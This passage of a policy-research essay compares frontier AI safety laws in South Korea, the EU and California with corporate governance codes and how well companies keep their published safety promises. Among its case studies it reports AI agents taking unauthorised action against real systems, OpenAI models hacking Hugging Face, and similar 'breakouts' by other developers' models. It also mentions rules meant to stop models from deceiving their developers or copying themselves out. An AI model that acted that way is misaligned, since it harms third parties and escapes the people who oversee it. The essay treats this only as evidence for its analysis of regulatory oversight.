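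The explanations will be easier to tell apart once the first Korean grace period ends, in January 2027 at the earliest. If the limit on fines was a temporary concession to a young industry, the government will probably raise it as the companies grow, as Japan did with its board rules. If the limit stays at ₩30 million while Korean developers approach the 10²⁶ threshold, it will seem much more likely that the government wanted to have safety duties without enforcing them.

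## Governments that adopt AI rules without binding force

South Korea's fines are low, but it has passed a statute. Most other governments without a frontier developer rely on guidance, national strategies and bills that their parliaments have not passed. These texts can share much of the vocabulary of the EU's AI Act and still leave every developer free to ignore them. The August 2026 working paper by Schwab and colleagues gives the most detailed evidence of how common this is, because they coded the texts section by section.

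### How the mapping works

The sample covers 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, France, Germany, Britain, Japan, Canada, Kenya, Nigeria and Peru. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and the websites of ministries and regulators. They kept a text if it defined general-purpose AI or a subtype such as generative AI, or if it responded to risks specific to these models, such as loss of control. This left 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills.

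They looked for rules in four areas, which run from anticipating a harm to reporting it:

- **Risk assessment:** a duty to identify risks that could seriously damage a whole sector or society.
- **Evaluation:** a duty to measure what a model does, or to check claims about it.
- **Prohibitions:** bans on particular uses, abilities or outcomes, and duties to watch for serious incidents.
- **Incident reporting:** a duty to notify someone after serious harm has occurred.

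For each provision, usually one section of a text, the researchers recorded who has to act, how firm the wording is, whether the text is binding law and, for incident reports, what happens if someone doesn't comply. They also recorded an absence as a finding when a full search found nothing in an area and an outside expert knew of no further text. Most trackers of AI policy list only what exists, so their readers cannot tell whether a country has no rule or nobody has looked for one. The database holds 382 provisions and 205 absences.

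The sample is not representative, and the researchers warn against generalising from it. They chose jurisdictions for regional spread and partly for the languages they could read. They left out the United States, China, military rules and most voluntary company commitments. The paper is a draft and contradicts itself in places. For example, one table lists a provision on evaluation for Taiwan, but the text counts Taiwan among the jurisdictions without one. The researchers share the coded provisions only on request, so outsiders cannot easily check most of the figures.

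### Wide coverage, little binding law

According to the paper's abstract, 16 of the 20 jurisdictions have provisions in at least three areas, but the conclusion gives 15. Germany may explain the difference, because it has its own provisions in only two areas but is covered in all four if EU law counts. Chile is in the group although its only text is a bill.

Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22 percent, are binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for 44 of them. Ten jurisdictions have no binding national provision, although EU law applies directly in two of these, France and Germany.

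The 22 percent figure measures how much of the published text is binding, not how strictly a country treats developers. The total includes strategies and unfinished bills, which could not bind anyone, and a long guideline with many sections counts for more than a short statute. Britain has 44 provisions, 12 of them binding, but all 12 are in laws on online safety and crime, and none imposes a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model. South Korea has only 16 provisions, but eight are binding and some of those apply to developers.

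| Area | Extent | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 16 jurisdictions, four with binding provisions | In 65% of provisions, the result need not go to any authority |
| Evaluation | 136 provisions, six of them binding | 90 provisions provide for self-assessment |
| Prohibitions | 127 bans | 56% do not specify who would notice a breach |
| Incident reporting | 27 provisions, in ten jurisdictions besides France and Germany | Only three set both a deadline and a penalty |

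Of the 101 texts, 42 define general-purpose AI or something equivalent. Only five of the 20 binding texts do, compared with 37 of the 81 others. A criminal law against sexual images of children can cover AI-generated ones without such a definition, but a duty to test powerful models is hard to enforce if nobody can tell which models it covers. Only the EU and South Korea set a threshold of computing power.

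The 65 percent figure for risk assessments also overstates the problem, because public authorities bear 46 percent of the duties to assess risk, and it matters little if one authority does not send its findings to another. But even if the 65 percent included all of those duties, the remaining 19 percent of provisions would let a company or other body keep its findings to itself. That is at least a third of the duties on anyone other than an authority.

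### A risk report in South Korea

South Korea has the fullest set of binding duties on developers in the sample outside the EU, so it shows what can happen to a risk report under a relatively strong law. Suppose an American developer finds that its new model could help attackers shut down a power grid. According to the news site Digital Today, the Korean safety duty applies only if the model was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, uses state-of-the-art technology, and poses a risk of broad and serious effects on people's fundamental rights.

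If the model meets all three conditions, the developer must assess and reduce the model's risks and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. A large foreign company without a Korean office, for example one whose revenue in the previous year was at least ₩1 trillion, submits its results through its local representative. Singapore addresses this kind of risk only in a voluntary testing framework that does not require companies to share their results, so a company may keep them to itself.

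The ministry can inspect a company it suspects of breaking the rules, demand its records and order it to correct the breach, but in 2026 it is generally deferring both investigations and fines. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, lists cases of serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations, as the exceptions. Officials can still read the report and talk to the developer. But the developer found the danger before anyone was hurt, so under the grace period the report would normally go no further than the ministry.

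Some gaps will remain after the grace period ends. Korea's AI safety institute has no enforcement powers. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) recommended amending the act so that the institute could test models already in use and publish its findings. *美, 프론티어 AI에 안보 고삐…"韓도 위험평가 체계 갖춰야* (이, 2026), in ZDNet Korea, reported that a Korean institute for national security strategy called in July 2026 for a national system for assessing the risks of frontier AI. Without such changes, the ministry may have to rely largely on what developers tell it.

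If someone used the model to attack a power grid, the developer would have no duty under the act to report the incident. The only Korean reporting provision that Schwab and colleagues found is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies. When they finished the paper, the government was consulting on a notice for developers above the computing threshold that may close part of this gap. According to another ZDNet Korea article, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026), a lawyer at an event in Seoul in November criticised the act for leaving unclear which companies bear which duties.

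Schwab and colleagues find that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models, but the body of their paper lists Article 30 of the Korean act as such a requirement. The Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) translates that article's title as "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness", which suggests government help more than an obligation. Schwab's team lacked fluent Korean and relied on AI translation, so it may have misread the article. The finding is probably right, though Article 32 requires developers to assess a model's risks, which they could hardly do without testing it.

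### Institutes that can test but not act

Eleven jurisdictions in the sample have a public body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on its findings. Britain's AI Security Institute tests for dangerous abilities and tries to get past models' safeguards, but it has no statutory mandate and tests only the models that companies choose to submit. In the summer of 2026 it disclosed 19 events, across ten test runs, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. The institute can publish such findings but cannot make developers change their models.

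Of the 144 public bodies that the researchers recorded, 31 were created specifically for AI, and only four of those have enforcement powers: the EU's AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates and a Kenyan commissioner's office that exists only in a bill. Most enforcement powers belong to older bodies such as financial regulators, which can act against the firms they supervise but not against a developer abroad.

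Most of the evaluation rules also name a kind of test without setting a passing threshold or describing a failure. Only two provisions in the sample, one from the EU and one from Britain, call for tests of how much a model adds to what a person could already do. This is the main question when the fear is that a model will help someone build a weapon.

The lack of powers may help, because a developer may share more with testers who cannot punish it. India has similarly chosen not to penalise those who report to its planned national incident database, and a committee of its central bank recommended tolerance towards financial firms that disclose problems in good faith. But Schwab and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that had left out penalties on purpose. Testing also matters most for dangerous models, and under a voluntary arrangement their developers can decline to submit them.

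### Guidance that works like law

Some rules without legal force still change what companies do. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Japan's 2026 guideline on buying generative AI requires testing before a system goes into use and after a major update, but it applies only to government suppliers. In the United Arab Emirates, a bank can lose its licence for ignoring the central bank's guidance on AI. In Chile, companies at first resisted a consumer agency's recommendation on transparency, but chatbots on commercial websites now identify themselves as AI.

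In Japan and the Emirates, the authority had some power over the companies before AI became an issue, as a stock exchange does over the companies it lists. The researchers label 32 provisions "comply or explain", but they use the term more loosely than the Cadbury committee did. Their label covers recommendations from any body with enforcement powers, whether or not companies must publish their reasons for departing from them.

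These cases give reason not to treat every non-binding rule as decoupling. Schwab and colleagues coded what the texts require but did not observe whether anyone complies. They interviewed experts only on Canada, Chile and Japan, and relied mostly on experts' written checks for the other jurisdictions. A better test of decoupling would compare what companies did before and after the guidance appeared, as the Chilean expert did informally for chatbots.

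### Imitation for reputation

Governments may adopt weak rules because they want to look responsible, so they use the vocabulary of respected countries whether or not they mean to enforce the rules. The wide coverage and the small share of binding law both fit this explanation, as does Chile's experience. One expert described the Chilean government's revised bill as closely modelled on the EU AI Act. Academics, companies and civil society groups all opposed the bill at public hearings, and the administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported it.

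But part of the similarity comes from the study's method. The researchers built their four areas and their definition of general-purpose AI from the EU AI Act, the OECD's work and a G7 code, and then searched for texts that matched. They did not trace wording from one country to another. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) describes the same difficulty with public lists of the AI systems that governments use. Das and Guha point out that identifying how a policy spread requires evidence of links between the adopters, such as borrowed templates, technical assistance or shared professional networks. The lists they compared shared a few basic fields but had not become significantly more alike over time.

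The choice of terms also counts against simple copying. Of the 52 definitions in the mapping, 27 use "generative AI" and only eight, including the EU's own, use "general-purpose AI". A government that copied the EU for prestige would probably have kept the EU's best-known term.

Officials' public statements are weak evidence of a government's motives, because a government that cared mainly about its image would be unlikely to admit it. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* quotes a deputy minister saying that the country was not boasting about being first and was starting from "the most basic level of global consensus". That could describe either imitation or caution. Drafting records and interviews with the people who wrote the rules would be better evidence.

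### Little power over foreign developers

A government may want binding rules but doubt that it can impose them on companies based elsewhere. Britain is the clearest example. In December 2026 its government opposed mandatory tests before release because it feared losing access to the newest American models, although intelligence agencies and some in Parliament wanted tests or stricter rules. *AI 안전 주도권도 기술력…영국 규제 논쟁이 던진 화두* (김, 2026) summarises the dispute from British press reports. That fear had a precedent, since Meta withheld models from Europe in 2024.

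Dependence on the American government for access to AI models is a further worry. *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026) reports that Ha Jung-woo, a senior official on South Korea's presidential AI council, warned in August 2026 that American export controls on the best models could return at any time. He cited a control that Washington had placed on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model in June. A government that fears losing access has another reason to avoid a dispute with AI companies or with Washington.

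The mapping fits fairly well with the explanation that governments mostly regulate what they can reach. Ninety of the 127 bans concern how people use AI, and only 24 concern what a model can do. A ban on an ability could apply before release, but a government can usually enforce a ban on a use only after someone has broken it. Of the evaluation provisions, 43 fall on organisations that use AI and 40 on those that provide it, and almost none of those 40 are binding.

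Two cases show that lack of power cannot be the whole explanation. South Korea has imposed duties on foreign developers even though its market is much smaller than the EU's. Canada could regulate Cohere, a developer of general-purpose models based in Toronto, without fear of losing foreign models, but it has no binding evaluation duty. An expert on Canada told the researchers that the government preferred sector-specific rules because it prioritised commercialising AI, an explanation closer to competition. In a piece on Canada's new strategy, the online forum Just Security says that countries like Canada have little control over the most extreme risks in any case. That may be true of models built abroad, but it does not explain Canada's weak rules for Cohere.

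### A first step before binding law

Some governments may have planned to start with voluntary rules and legislate later. Of the 136 evaluation provisions, 23 set up institutes, testing programmes or similar arrangements without requiring anyone to take a test. Singapore has proposed a basic set of safety tests and, eventually, an accreditation scheme for testers. Okolo and Raji describe the African Union's AI strategy as non-binding guidance that prepares the way for a binding regional agreement. Starting this way can make sense where a state cannot yet enforce a statute. Okolo and Raji also cite critics who worry that countries copying European rules may lack the capacity to enforce them.

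Other cases suggest that the second step may never come. Brazil's unfinished AI bill dates from 2023 and Chile's from 2024. South Africa withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026. The expert on Canada did not expect the country to adopt a general AI law. Because the mapping shows one moment, a government preparing a statute looks the same as one that has stopped at guidance. Schwab and colleagues suggest repeating the mapping in a year. That would show which governments had moved beyond guidance, but not whether they had planned to.

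Australia is already moving toward broader binding rules. At the end of July it had 45 provisions, more than any jurisdiction outside the EU, but the only binding ones applied to particular sectors. By mid-November its government was working on legislation to require risk assessments and incident reports, according to *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026). This sequence is consistent with voluntary rules being a deliberate first step, and Japan tightened its rules on company boards in the same way. But Australia may also have changed its mind after the EU and the American states acted. If its law imposes these duties on American developers and they keep selling there, governments with similar markets will find it harder to justify weak rules by saying they lack power.

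## Whether companies do what their published policies say

Governments that make AI rules binding still have to check whether companies follow them. This is unusually hard under the frontier AI laws because developers write much of the standard themselves. With a corporate governance code, a committee writes the standard and the company only decides whether to follow it. Both systems depend on outsiders to compare a company's published statements with what it does, and researchers have been checking such statements by listed companies since the 1990s.

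### British companies under comply or explain

Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2005), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, analysed the annual reports of 245 British companies, the non-financial members of the FTSE 350 index of the largest firms on the London exchange, from the end of 1998 to the middle of 2004. They recorded whether each company complied each year with eight provisions of the Combined Code, which replaced the Cadbury Code in 1998, and what reason any company that did not comply gave. The provisions included limiting directors' contracts to a year and setting up an audit committee.

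On average, 76.7 percent of companies complied with each provision in 1998 and 91.4 percent in 2004. The share following all eight provisions rose from under 10 percent to 56 percent over the same period. Compliance rose most where the new code went further than the Cadbury Code. For example, the share of companies with one-year contracts for directors rose from 35 to 80 percent.

The explanations were much worse. Companies in the sample departed from a provision 1,576 times, and in 17 percent of these cases they gave no reason at all, which broke the one compulsory rule. The researchers sorted the reasons given by whether they referred to anything specific and verifiable about the company. GlaxoSmithKline's 2002 explanation counted as specific because it argued that longer contracts, with their clauses against working for competitors, protected its intellectual property. Reuters' 1999 explanation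 counted as general because it said only that a senior independent director was unnecessary at present. For most provisions, about two departures in ten had no explanation, six had a general one and two had a specific one. The count of specific explanations is generous, since the researchers did not judge whether the reasons made business sense.

Companies rarely improved an explanation for not complying once they had written it, and repeated it every year until they complied. The average quality of explanations rose after 2001, but mainly because the companies with the weakest ones switched to compliance sooner. Arcot and colleagues conclude that shareholders pressed for compliance and paid little attention to the reasons companies gave.

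Investors who did read companies' reasons for not complying might have profited. Shares in companies that either complied or gave specific explanations returned 5 percent a year more than shares in the rest, and over 12 percent more after adjustment for company size and for share price relative to book value. Compliance alone made no significant difference. Poor explanations were probably a sign of poor management, since a 12 percent gap is too large to come from a few sentences in an annual report. The researchers also had not controlled for the tendency of rising shares to keep rising.

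Shareholders in the supermarket chain Morrison enforced the code only after they had lost money. Morrison had no non-executive directors, departed from six of the eight provisions and gave weak reasons or none. Nobody seems to have objected while the business did well. In 2004 it bought a rival, Safeway, and then issued four profit warnings in quick succession. Under pressure from shareholders, Morrison appointed its first non-executive director in March 2005 and four more by September. The same delay would do far more harm if the loss were an AI-enabled attack.

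Later evidence from Britain is similar. *More scrutiny on the way for 'comply or explain'* (Hinks, 2015) reports that the Financial Reporting Council found 94 percent of companies complied with all, or all but one or two, of the code's provisions in 2014. The council's chairman nevertheless announced a review of the explanations. In a more recent article published by the Institute of Directors, a former fund manager argues that comply or explain has outlived its usefulness. On this account, index funds own shares in thousands of companies and cannot study each one, so a company that departs from any of the code's 41 provisions risks criticism whatever its reasons, and most companies just comply. If that is right, a very high compliance rate partly reflects the failure of the "explain" half of the system.

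### Adopting the words without the practice

Compliance figures also depend heavily on what companies report about themselves. In the 1990s many large German companies announced that they would pursue "shareholder value", the mainly American idea that managers should run a company for its owners above all. Peer Fiss and Edward Zajac compared such announcements with what the companies did in *The Diffusion of Ideas over Contested Terrain* (2004). Some companies professed the idea without practising it, though this was less common where the people with power over the company were strongly committed to the idea. Drawing on the work of the management scholar Krenn, Cuomo and colleagues similarly conclude that companies comply with governance codes more in form than in substance.

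Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguish two kinds of decoupling in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012). One is policy without practice, as in the German companies. The other is practice without results, where an organisation does what it promised but this contributes little to the intended goal. For example, an independent director may attend every meeting and still miss a fraud. They expect practice without results to become more common, because auditors and reporting rules make it harder to skip a promised activity but do not show whether it works.

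An AI developer could fail in either way. It might promise to test each model for the ability to help make biological weapons and then release one untested. Or it might run every promised test, but with tests that are too easy to fool or too narrow to detect the danger. An inspector who compares the safety framework with the company's records would catch a missing test but not an inadequate one.

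### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice is the closest AI equivalent of comply or explain. A provider of the most powerful general-purpose models can show that it meets its safety duties under the AI Act by signing and following the Code's safety chapter. Kodama and Chen name OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign. The European Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included no Chinese developers.

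Some of the commitments are specific enough to check. Outside evaluators should get enough computing power, documentation and time to test a new model, and the Code recommends at least 20 working days. Where security allows, they may also get a version of the model with few safeguards. Signatories must protect their models against outside thieves and insiders, which under the Code include models that try to copy themselves out of the company. They must report serious disruption to critical infrastructure within two days, a serious security breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harm within 15. They must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and submit a final report on the root cause within 60 days of resolving the incident.

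The Commission's guidelines suggest that companies that do not sign the Code carry out a gap analysis, comparing their own measures with those in the Code. The Commission also warns that these companies may face more requests for information and access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how the companies work.

A developer outside the Code must still satisfy the AI Act, so its explanation can justify a different method but not a lower level of safety. In Britain, the matter ended once shareholders accepted a company's reasons. The developer's explanation also goes to a regulator with the power to demand more, whereas British explanations went to shareholders who seldom read them. The developer need not publish its gap analysis.

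The extra questions give companies a reason to sign even if they have doubts about the Code. British companies seem to have complied for a similar reason, after finding that explaining was more trouble than it was worth. The number of signatories is therefore weak evidence of how many companies have changed their practice. The AI Office's demands for documents will provide better evidence.

### California's duty to publish and follow

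California's SB 53 requires each large frontier developer to publish a framework on its website describing how it assesses catastrophic risks, works with third parties and secures its models, among other topics. The law has no standard list of safety measures to comply with or depart from, so the developer chooses the content, but it must follow what it publishes. If it makes a significant change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*). The state can fine it for publishing no framework, breaking the framework, making false statements about it or failing to report an incident.

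| | British governance code | EU Code of Practice | EU, without signing | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reads the document | Shareholders | The AI Office | The AI Office | Anyone, on the developer's website |
| What they can check | Whether the company gave reasons, and whether these sound convincing | Documents and, if necessary, the model itself | The same, probably with more requests | The framework's wording against public information and tips from staff |
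| Penalty | Lost votes or a lower share price, and public censure for saying nothing | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same | Up to $1 million per violation |

For a developer with a turnover of $10 billion, the largest EU fine would be $300 million, or 300 times the most California can charge for one violation. But the Californian framework is public, so anyone can point out where a new release contradicts it, while in Europe most of the material goes only to the AI Office.

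California keeps other information confidential. Developers send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. The law firm Skadden says in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) that their incident reports are exempt from public records law. The public gets only a yearly summary, which shows roughly how many incidents occurred but names no company, so readers can't tell which developer's framework failed to prevent them.

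Employees are the most likely source of evidence that a company has broken its published policies. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments to SB 53 that narrowed its whistleblower protections to staff who work on risk. Kodama and Chen point out that an older Californian labour law protects any employee in the state who reports a suspected violation of a statute, including SB 53. An engineer outside the risk team is therefore protected if she reports that the company has broken its published safety framework, but she has much less protection if she reports a danger that the framework does not mention.

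### Two early tests of SB 53

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about a month after it took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, described as the first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the framework required safeguards at that level against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

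OpenAI denied breaking the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It said the safeguards apply only when a model combines high cyber ability with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently over long periods). GPT-5.3-Codex, it said, lacked this autonomy. The company admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the model's safety report. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups behind SB 53, read the same documents and found no ambiguity. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

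Much of the dispute is about the meaning of a passage that OpenAI wrote and could have changed before the release. The law would then have required little more than publishing the change with a justification. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation embarrassing for this reason. OpenAI also has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgement. If those tests are poor, the company may have followed its framework and still released a model that needed the safeguards. Companies can be penalised under SB 53 for breaking their published commitments, but the law provides no remedy when a test they committed to does not work.

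A more serious incident followed in July, when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. None of these events triggered California's law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, and the public learned of the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI disclosed it. The law's list of reportable incidents probably explains why. As Kodama and Chen summarise it, the list covers death or injury from loss of control or stolen models, a catastrophe that has happened, and a model that deceives its own developer to get around its controls. Hacking another company without injuring anyone may not fall under any of these.

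Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that it was a mistake to leave such incidents out (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A group of state attorneys general instead used older laws, demanding information from OpenAI and asserting that it may have violated consumer protection and privacy statutes (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August to extend the law. One expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might also hold back OpenAI's competitors.

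### What the scores measure

Researchers have tried to measure more systematically whether AI developers keep their promises. The earliest set of promises dates from 2023, when the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading companies on testing, security and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues split these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of the 16 signatories had met them. Two researchers scored every case separately and agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

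On average, companies met 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. Companies that signed in the first round averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for those that signed in the second. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. The paper gives the average there as both 17 and 22.9 percent, but only 17 percent can be right, because 11 companies scored zero and none scored above 66.7 percent.

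These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. The companies had promised to protect their models but not to publish how, and a company may reasonably keep its security arrangements secret. The scores can also overstate compliance. Most companies got full scores for marking AI-generated images and sound, though half of the 16 do not make models that produce either. The researchers also could not tell whether the commitments had changed what companies did, since the highest scorers may already have been doing these things.

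The Seoul commitments of 2024 are easier to check because signatories promised to publish a safety framework. Eight of the 20 had not done so by November 2025, including all three Chinese companies, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) from the non-profit SaferAI scored the 12 frameworks that did exist against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic. These scores are far below the White House scores mainly because Stelling and colleagues assessed how much the companies' promises contained, while Wang and colleagues assessed whether companies had kept their promises.

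A company that matched the best of the 12 frameworks on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median, so companies could close much of the shortfall without new science. The gap was widest in governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. Independent checks on managers were central to the Cadbury Code, so AI developers are weakest in the area where other companies have the most experience.

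The frameworks also use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development. Promises worded this way are hard to break, which limits what California's attorney general could prove in court. Stelling and colleagues say it remains legally unclear what counts as violating a framework.

The latest grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, had a panel of reviewers grade nine developers on the American school scale. Of the three Chinese developers, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got D− overall and DeepSeek got F. The next table lists the other six developers' grades alongside their decisions on the EU Code.

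| Developer | Signed the EU Code's safety chapter | Grade for safety frameworks | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C |
| Meta | No | C− | D+ |
| xAI | Yes | D | F |
| Mistral | Yes | F | F |

Meta, the only one of the six companies that refused to sign the Code, has a better framework grade than two of the signatories. Six companies are too few for a statistical test, but nothing in the table suggests that the signatories are the more careful developers. Public grades also cannot establish whether xAI, Mistral or any other signatory is breaking the Code, because signatories give their frameworks to the AI Office and need not publish them in full. Mistral, for example, might have a detailed framework that the panel never saw.

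No comparable scores exist yet for the frameworks that companies published under SB 53. Anthropic released a Frontier Compliance Framework for the law in December 2025 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. A company with two documents can put its more ambitious promises in the voluntary one, where breaking them carries less legal risk, so a researcher who scores only one document will misjudge what the company has bound itself to do.

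### Who could check the claims

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Both disputes in 2026 are consistent with this argument, since a watchdog group raised one and the company disclosed the other.

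*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report published in November by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, is more favourable to the law. Lead writer Scott Singer and his colleagues see SB 53 mainly as a way to collect evidence. Because companies know most about their models, the law leaves them to design their own safety practices and disclose the results, which government bodies then verify. The report acknowledges that much of this verification is still missing. It recommends that California strengthen the organisations that evaluate models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The state also has to decide how detailed a framework must be, which would affect how many promises are specific enough to break.

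Few people can do this work, and they move between the organisations involved. Since working on the Carnegie report, one contributor has joined the Californian office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Such moves spread expertise but make it harder to find an auditor with no ties to the companies.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines a proper audit as outside verification of a developer's safety claims, based on deep, secure access to non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous checks that would work even if someone tried to deceive the auditor. By this standard, even the best outside assessments fall short of what is normal in older industries, because the assessors see too little inside information. Financial auditors have had such access for decades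 but still missed governance failures like Polly Peck, so auditors need access, but it doesn't guarantee that they will find problems.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, used about $400,000 worth of computing on OpenAI's models to investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). OpenAI provided the computing free of charge, and the investigators relied on a model from the same family as the ones that took part in the attack. Few non-profits could pay for that much computing themselves. An auditor that needs a company's free computing and its model to investigate it is less independent than the Illinois audit law assumes, though this does not make METR's findings wrong.

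California is trying to build up a supply of AI auditors through two laws that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). The state has until January 2028, when Illinois's compulsory audits begin, to certify organisations that can verify AI models. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own auditing regime before national and international standards were ready. The European AI Office instead relies partly on a panel of 60 independent experts, appointed in June 2026, who can alert it to dangerous models.

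### Whether promises turn into practice

A gap between a company's policy and its practice may be an early stage of change. Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen argue in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013) that announcing ambitions they have not met can lead companies to meet them, because staff, customers and critics then hold them to their words.

The British record partly supports this. Many companies that ignored the Combined Code in 1998 followed it by 2004, and one-year contracts became normal within about five years. However, every company in the sample was subject to the code, so there was no comparison group, and some of the change might have happened anyway after Enron collapsed. The improvement was also limited to things shareholders could count. Companies appointed the directors the code called for and shortened contracts, but those that departed from the code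 rarely got better at explaining why.

AI developers provide some evidence for the same argument. Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by late 2025, up from none before September 2023. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its commitments only because OpenAI had published them. The Next Web reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules because of a months-long breakout by its agents before the Hugging Face attack.

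However, Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments when they revised their frameworks, without clearly justifying the change. Several companies also judge their risks relative to those of competitors, so one developer's lower standards could become an excuse for others to lower theirs. Between the winter of 2025 and the summer of 2026, the Future of Life Institute's overall grades fell for OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek and rose only for Meta.

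British companies could not edit the Combined Code, so they could close the gap between text and practice only by changing what they did. The committees that revised the code mostly made it stricter. An AI developer writes its own policy, so it can also close the gap by weakening its promises. Stelling and colleagues complain that without a record of changes, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat. SB 53 should help with this for large developers, which must now publish a justification within 30 days of any significant change to their frameworks. Researchers could compare successive versions, as others have done with privacy policies, and count how often a company changed a promise shortly before a release that would have broken it.

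## What governance codes predict for AI safety rules

Researchers have had three decades to watch governance codes spread, but only about two years to watch AI safety rules do so. The history of governance codes suggests five predictions about AI safety rules. These are inferences that do not appear in the studies of governance codes, so the table pairs each with an observation that would show it to be wrong.

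| Prediction | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Duties to publish spread faster than compulsory outside audits | Most of the next five jurisdictions to pass frontier laws require outside audits |
| Early adopters speed up adoption more than later ones do | Adoption among the remaining US states speeds up more after the tenth frontier law than after the third |
| Strict clauses come late where they would bind a powerful local interest | By the end of 2028, places with frontier developers have stricter binding rules than similar places without them |
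| Scandals set the timing | Binding frontier laws pass no more often in the year after a serious incident than at other times |
| Similar texts hide unequal enforcement | By 2029, California, New York and Illinois have all used their powers, and about equally often |

### Publishing before auditing

Within three years of the first strict rule on board committees, 46 percent of European code issuers had adopted one, according to Gerner-Beuerle. The strict rule on independent directors had reached only 4 percent after three years and 13 percent after nine. But much of this gap arises because the count starts in 1992 for independent directors and in 2002 for committees, when 17 countries already had codes to amend. Among the issuers that eventually adopted each rule, the median adoption year was 2003 for independent directors and 2004 for committees.

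Committees still ended slightly ahead, and stewardship codes provide better support for the prediction. Their principles on voting and conflicts of interest spread almost everywhere, but many countries left out the principle on confronting companies that ignore their investors.

AI rules fit the prediction better than governance codes do. All three American state laws require developers to publish a safety framework, but only Illinois requires an outside audit. The EU's AI Act itself does not require outside evaluation, but the Code of Practice does, with two exceptions. CSIS reports that industry objected to this requirement as going beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the Code's working groups, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

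Two possible explanations for the gap are company opposition and a shortage of qualified people. Gerner-Beuerle notes that small economies may not have enough people who qualify as independent directors. Similarly, the California committee that added an audit clause to SB 53 postponed it to 2030 because few firms could do the work. Illinois and a pending Michigan bill also put legal duties on auditors, which CSIS thinks could discourage the independent researchers who now evaluate models.

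If the shortage of auditors is the main obstacle, audits should start to catch up after January 2028, when California is due to have certified its first verifiers. If company opposition matters more, having more auditors will make little difference.

### The influence of early adopters

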